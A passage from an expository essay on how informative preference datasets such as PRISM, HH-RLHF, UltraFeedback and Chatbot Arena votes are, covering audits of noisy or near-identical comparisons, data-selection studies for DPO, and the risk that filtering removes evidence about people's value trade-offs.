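PRISM shows that the mix of topics can affect which model looks best. By design, about two-thirds of its conversations concern values or controversy. One model, zephyr-7b, ranked highly in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. Similarly, anyone who treated the stress test's most disputed requests as typical would overestimate, by a factor of almost five, how often all five OpenAI models break the rules. Even the stress test's random sample contains only requests designed to create a conflict.

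Selecting items because annotators disagreed about them also exaggerates the disagreement. In the earlier example, three annotators with the same view split two to one on 27 percent of items because of slips. If researchers kept only those items, a third of the answers to each would be dissents, although the error rate was 10 percent. To avoid this, researchers can use one set of answers to find disputed items and ask new annotators to judge them. Including a random sample of ordinary requests would also show how common the disputes are.

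## Audits: how informative are existing preference datasets?

Most developers train on general-purpose preference datasets, whose makers were not looking for conflicts between values. A learner may therefore gain almost nothing from many of the comparisons in them. Several research groups have examined the comparisons to check this, but their results are easy to misread because a comparison that is useless for one aim can be valuable for another.

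### Four ways a comparison can be uninformative

- **Near-identical responses:** two summaries differ by a word or two, so the annotator has almost nothing to choose between.
- **A broken response:** one answer stops mid-sentence or is gibberish, so nearly everyone picks the other.
- **A repeated lesson:** the dataset already contains 1,000 comparisons in which people prefer a numbered list, and this is another.
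- **A random label:** the annotator guessed or clicked the wrong button.

| | Learning one person's trade-offs | Learning how people differ | Training a model that people like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical responses | Reveals almost nothing | Reveals almost nothing | Teaches almost nothing |
| A broken response | Reveals almost nothing | Reveals almost nothing | Useful while the model still makes that mistake |
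| A repeated lesson | Sharpens one weight but not the others | Useful if a new person answers | Teaches less each time |
| A random label | Makes preferences look weaker | Can look like a difference in values | Weakens the training signal |

Easy comparisons lose the largest share of their information when some labels are random. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes that an annotator follows the logistic model with some probability and otherwise tosses a coin. If someone guesses on 20 percent of questions, a comparison between two equally preferred options keeps 64 percent of its Fisher information. A question that they would otherwise answer the same way 99 percent of the time keeps less than 7 percent, because guesses on that question produce about 12 times as many unexpected answers as genuine slips do.

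Guessing therefore concentrates the information in fewer choices. If the person in the earlier record of 100 job choices also guessed 5 percent of the time, and the observer knew this, the dilemma's share of the information would rise from 47 to 75 percent.

Aczel and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability from how well their answers fit the overall ranking, and give unreliable annotators less influence. This makes sense for judging which of two compressed images looks better. But in a dataset about values, a careful annotator with unusual priorities could get the same low score as someone who guesses.

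### Small gaps between responses

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets that developers use for DPO. A separate reward model scored both responses in each pair. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the preferred response got the higher score in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. The paper suggests that some recorded choices may be arbitrary or between near-identical texts.

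In HelpSteer, the gaps between the two scores in each pair cluster around zero. In the fifth dataset, which contains only code, some pairs are two programs that do the same thing, and the preferred one just has more comments. TuluDPO also duplicates a substantial part of UltraFeedback.

Small score gaps are only indirect evidence that many responses are near-identical, because two very different answers can also score the same if their strengths balance out. An auditor has to compare the texts as well as their scores to tell these revealing pairs from near-copies.

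The reward model agreed with the labels about as often as InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another, so its disagreement with 20 to 30 percent of the labels doesn't prove that those labels are wrong.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They removed duplicates and poorly written prompts, and kept pairs in which the reward model agreed with the label. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30 percent fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five. All eight models they tested had a higher average score on 14 benchmarks when trained on UltraMix than when trained on TuluDPO. A Llama model with eight billion parameters averaged 56.0 with UltraMix and 54.0 with TuluDPO.

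An earlier version with 170,000 pairs did worse than TuluDPO on coding and on following precise instructions. Its filters had apparently removed some useful pairs, and Djuhera and colleagues improved the results by adding pairs on mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual questions. These gains show that the data can be trimmed for training, but not which pairs reveal people's values, because most of the benchmarks have correct answers.

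### What people's choices are about

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. This produced 4,469 distinct labels, such as "simplicity of language". They grouped similar labels and kept the groups that appeared in at least 1 percent of the comparisons. These 21 categories cover more than 89 percent of the labels.

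The most common categories, which could overlap, were clarity (48 percent of comparisons), thoroughness (39 percent) and accuracy (29 percent). As a check, 50 people looked at some of the choices and picked likely reasons from a list. They selected "other reasons" only about 8 percent of the time, so the categories seem plausible, although participants were guessing at someone else's reasons.

Vodrahalli and colleagues' figure measures how many of GPT-4o's labels the 21 categories cover. They describe the categories as capturing variation across individuals, but they did not track how individuals differ. The cutoff also excludes rare considerations by design. A value that decided 150 of the choices would be left out, however much those 150 people cared about it.

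The result suggests that many comparisons in the dataset reveal the same few preferences. It can't show how many comparisons involve a trade-off, because each label describes what the preferred response offered and not what the person gave up. Someone who chose a clear answer may have given up detail for it, or the other answer may have been worse in every way.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, from seven datasets. They then trained a small neural network to describe how the two responses in each pair differ, using 32 features per dataset. Only about four features apply to a typical pair, yet on average they achieve 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

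Across the datasets, people preferred direct answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points. The datasets could measure different things because PRISM's responses often differed in whether the model engaged with a sensitive question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content and values.

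Even a strong pattern in annotators' choices may not reflect their values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning, so indifference to the environment is probably not the main explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic when it is relevant.

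*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an older audit, counted values more directly by labeling 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. It classified 37 percent under information seeking, 31 percent under wisdom and knowledge, and only 3 percent under justice and rights. Each text got a single label, so the audit could not detect conflicts between values.

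A small share may also be enough in a large dataset. HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons, so 3 percent is roughly 5,000. Whether those are enough depends on how many people answered them and whether the responses offered a real choice.

### How common are trade-offs?

None of these audits counts trade-offs between values. The closest substitute is a count of pairs in which each response is better on a different desirable quality. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) reports such conflicts in 12 percent of HelpSteer pairs when comparing responses on three qualities, and in 18 percent when comparing them on five. In BeaverTails, a safety dataset, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in 54 percent of pairs.

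*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports even more conflict in responses that a language model wrote to prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. One reward model scored the responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The two ranked only 26 percent of pairs the same way, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Although these responses are not from the datasets themselves, they suggest that trade-offs are easy to produce when prompts invite harmful answers.

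These counts are strong evidence that trade-offs are not rare in safety data, but they don't show that the trade-offs are close. If one response gives working instructions for a bomb and the other refuses, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but almost everyone will choose the refusal. And if annotators rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, nobody has to decide which matters more.

Movva and colleagues' results suggest how people decide these conflicts. In 9 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, the responses differed in whether the model engaged with a violent or illegal request. Engaging lowered the chance of winning by 14 points, which would mean a split of about 57 to 43 if the responses were otherwise equally good. On Chatbot Arena, 16 percent of pairs differed in whether the model refused, and refusing lowered the chance of winning by 31 points. Annotators within each group therefore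 often disagreed, and the two groups leaned in opposite directions. The prompts and the annotators' instructions also differed, so we can't attribute this contrast to values alone.

Developers have a reason to remove such conflicts. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* tested a method that uses DPO to train a separate model for each quality and then blends the models. When 90 percent of the training pairs contained a conflict, the blended models were hardly better than the original. Conflicting pairs hinder this method, even though they might reveal how people weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

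### Close contests between models

Chatbot Arena's votes also show how often two models are nearly tied. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, excluding tie votes. In six pairs, or 17.6 percent, the preference margin was at most 0.10, meaning the better model won no more than 60 percent of the time. The share was 14.2 percent in a dataset of image comparisons and 41 percent in one of code comparisons.

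The number of votes needed to detect the better model 90 percent of the time, using the usual 5 percent significance level, is about

2.63 / (preference margin)²

If one model beats another in 56 percent of the votes in a small trial, the margin is 0.06 and the formula gives about 731 votes as the number needed. Lee reports that comparisons on Chatbot Arena typically have 500 votes or fewer, so a test of these two models would often be inconclusive even though one is better.

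Most of the 34 contests were much easier to settle. Their median margin was 0.321, meaning that the better model won about 82 percent of the time, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 26 votes. Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons have small margins, but explains that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes and are therefore overrepresented among pairs with at least 200.

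Lee also asked whether evaluators could use fewer votes by focusing on the most revealing kinds of prompt. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds. If the better model wins 60 percent of the time on each, every vote is equally useful, so targeting can't help. If it wins 80 percent of the time on one kind and 50 percent on the rest, all the evidence comes from a tenth of the prompts. Evaluators could then use a few votes to find that kind and collect the rest on it.

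Lee found that the evidence was mostly spread out, both on Chatbot Arena and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions. Lee proves that when evidence is spread out this way, sampling each kind of prompt in proportion to how common it is does about as well in the worst case as any other plan. This is evidence against concentration, but only for the question of which model wins.

Lee's analysis reveals little about how much weight people give to different values. Two models may be tied overall even if hardly any comparisons between them are close, because one writes better code and the other better poems. The analysis also groups votes by prompt rather than by person, so it can't show whether a few choices would reveal most of what one voter cares about.

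Another study of the same website seems to show that influence on the rankings is extremely concentrated in a few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355.

The two votes mattered because the top two models were almost tied. In both votes, one of them had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such a loss is very unlikely under the logistic model, so it lowers the loser's score more than an ordinary loss would. Huang and colleagues found these votes by searching for the most influential ones, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. A language model also judged both votes atypical of what users prefer. As with the most surprising candy choices,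 a vote can have a large influence because it was an accident.

### Training on a fraction of the data

If a dataset contains many uninformative comparisons, a model trained without them should do as well. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Less is More* by keeping only pairs in which the preferred response seemed much better. They estimated the gap in quality with a large reward model and with the rewards implied by a small language model after brief DPO training, and ranked a pair low if either estimate was small.

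An eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 19 percent of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after training on the selected tenth of UltraFeedback, 15 percent after training on the full dataset, and 11 percent after training on a random tenth. In another test, 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as a full set 20 times as large.

Smaller tests on other datasets gave mixed results. For summaries of Reddit posts, 2,000 selected pairs led to a win rate of 83 percent, compared with 37 percent for the full dataset. For HH-RLHF, the win rate was 90 percent with selected pairs and 92 percent with the full dataset. GPT-4 picked the winners in these tests.

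Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed the preference pairs that were hardest to learn. They measured difficulty by training models on half of a dataset and checking how badly those models predicted the labels in the other half. Training on the easiest 50 percent of UltraFeedback raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO.

To test whether the hard pairs were mislabeled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent in another dataset. Performance still fell when the model trained on them. This makes it unlikely that most of those labels were backwards, but it doesn't rule out random labels, which would still be random after being reversed. The best share of the data to keep also rose with model size, from 64 percent for a model with three billion parameters to 81 percent for one with 14 billion, which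 is better evidence that the hard pairs contain something to learn.

Both studies show that much of the data is unnecessary, or even harmful, for training a particular model with DPO. They don't support the idea that datasets need more close calls. Deng and colleagues kept pairs with wide gaps, and in most of their tests, pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than random ones.

### Why deletion is riskier for learning values

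The same filters could remove most of what a dataset reveals about values. In the record of 100 job choices, a filter that kept the 90 most predictable ones would delete all nine small close calls and the dilemma. With constant noise, those ten choices contain 58 percent of the information about how much the person values an hour, or all of it if the observer has to estimate the noise. A model trained on the other 90 choices could still predict new easy choices almost perfectly.

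Filters that use the labels also distort the remaining data. Suppose 73 of 100 people take a job near a parent and 27 take a better-paid one. If a filter deletes answers that contradict the expected winner, only the 73 remain, and an observer who took them at face value would conclude that nobody would choose the money.

Deng and colleagues partly intend this effect. They show that label errors make a model's estimated preferences too weak, and argue that selecting pairs with wide gaps compensates by strengthening them. This may be a sensible correction for training, but the two distortions may not cancel, and someone measuring trade-offs needs the strength of each preference to be right.

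Hard pairs may also be the ones on which people differ. Gao and colleagues classify a pair as difficult if a model trained on other pairs fails to predict its label. The model could fail because the annotator guessed, because the question was subtle, or because the annotator had different priorities from most others. Deleting difficult pairs can therefore remove subtle judgments and minority priorities along with guesses.

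### How far the charge holds for each aim

The evidence that much of the data in existing preference datasets is uninformative is strongest for training. Duplicates, noisy labels and examples that teach the same thing are common enough that developers can often discard a large part of a dataset and get a better model. How much they can discard depends on the dataset, the size of the model and the benchmark, as the results for HH-RLHF and for larger models show.

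Anonymous labels may be the main obstacle to learning how people differ. Movva and colleagues could study individual annotators in Community Alignment because the dataset records who answered each comparison. Annotators differed most on whether they preferred paragraphs to lists. Most favored lists, but an estimated 18 percent favored paragraphs.

It is plausible but unproven that existing preference datasets reveal little about one person's trade-offs. Audits show that style and clarity explain many choices, and stylistic preferences may reveal little about someone's deeper values. But conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are common in some datasets, and nobody has measured how many of them are close calls for the person answering.

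Movva and colleagues came closest to testing concentration in one person's choices. They used up to 16 conversations per annotator to estimate how much weight that person gave to paragraph formatting, then used that estimate to predict the person's other choices. With only a few conversations per person, choosing those whose responses differed most in format improved predictions more than choosing at random. The gains were small, at most about one point on a 100-point accuracy scale, and the preference tested was about formatting.

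Researchers could run a similar test on values. They would estimate annotators' weights from all their answers, delete either the easiest or the hardest half, and see which deletion made it harder to predict how the same people resolve new trade-offs. Community Alignment would be a reasonable dataset to start with because it has many comparisons per person.
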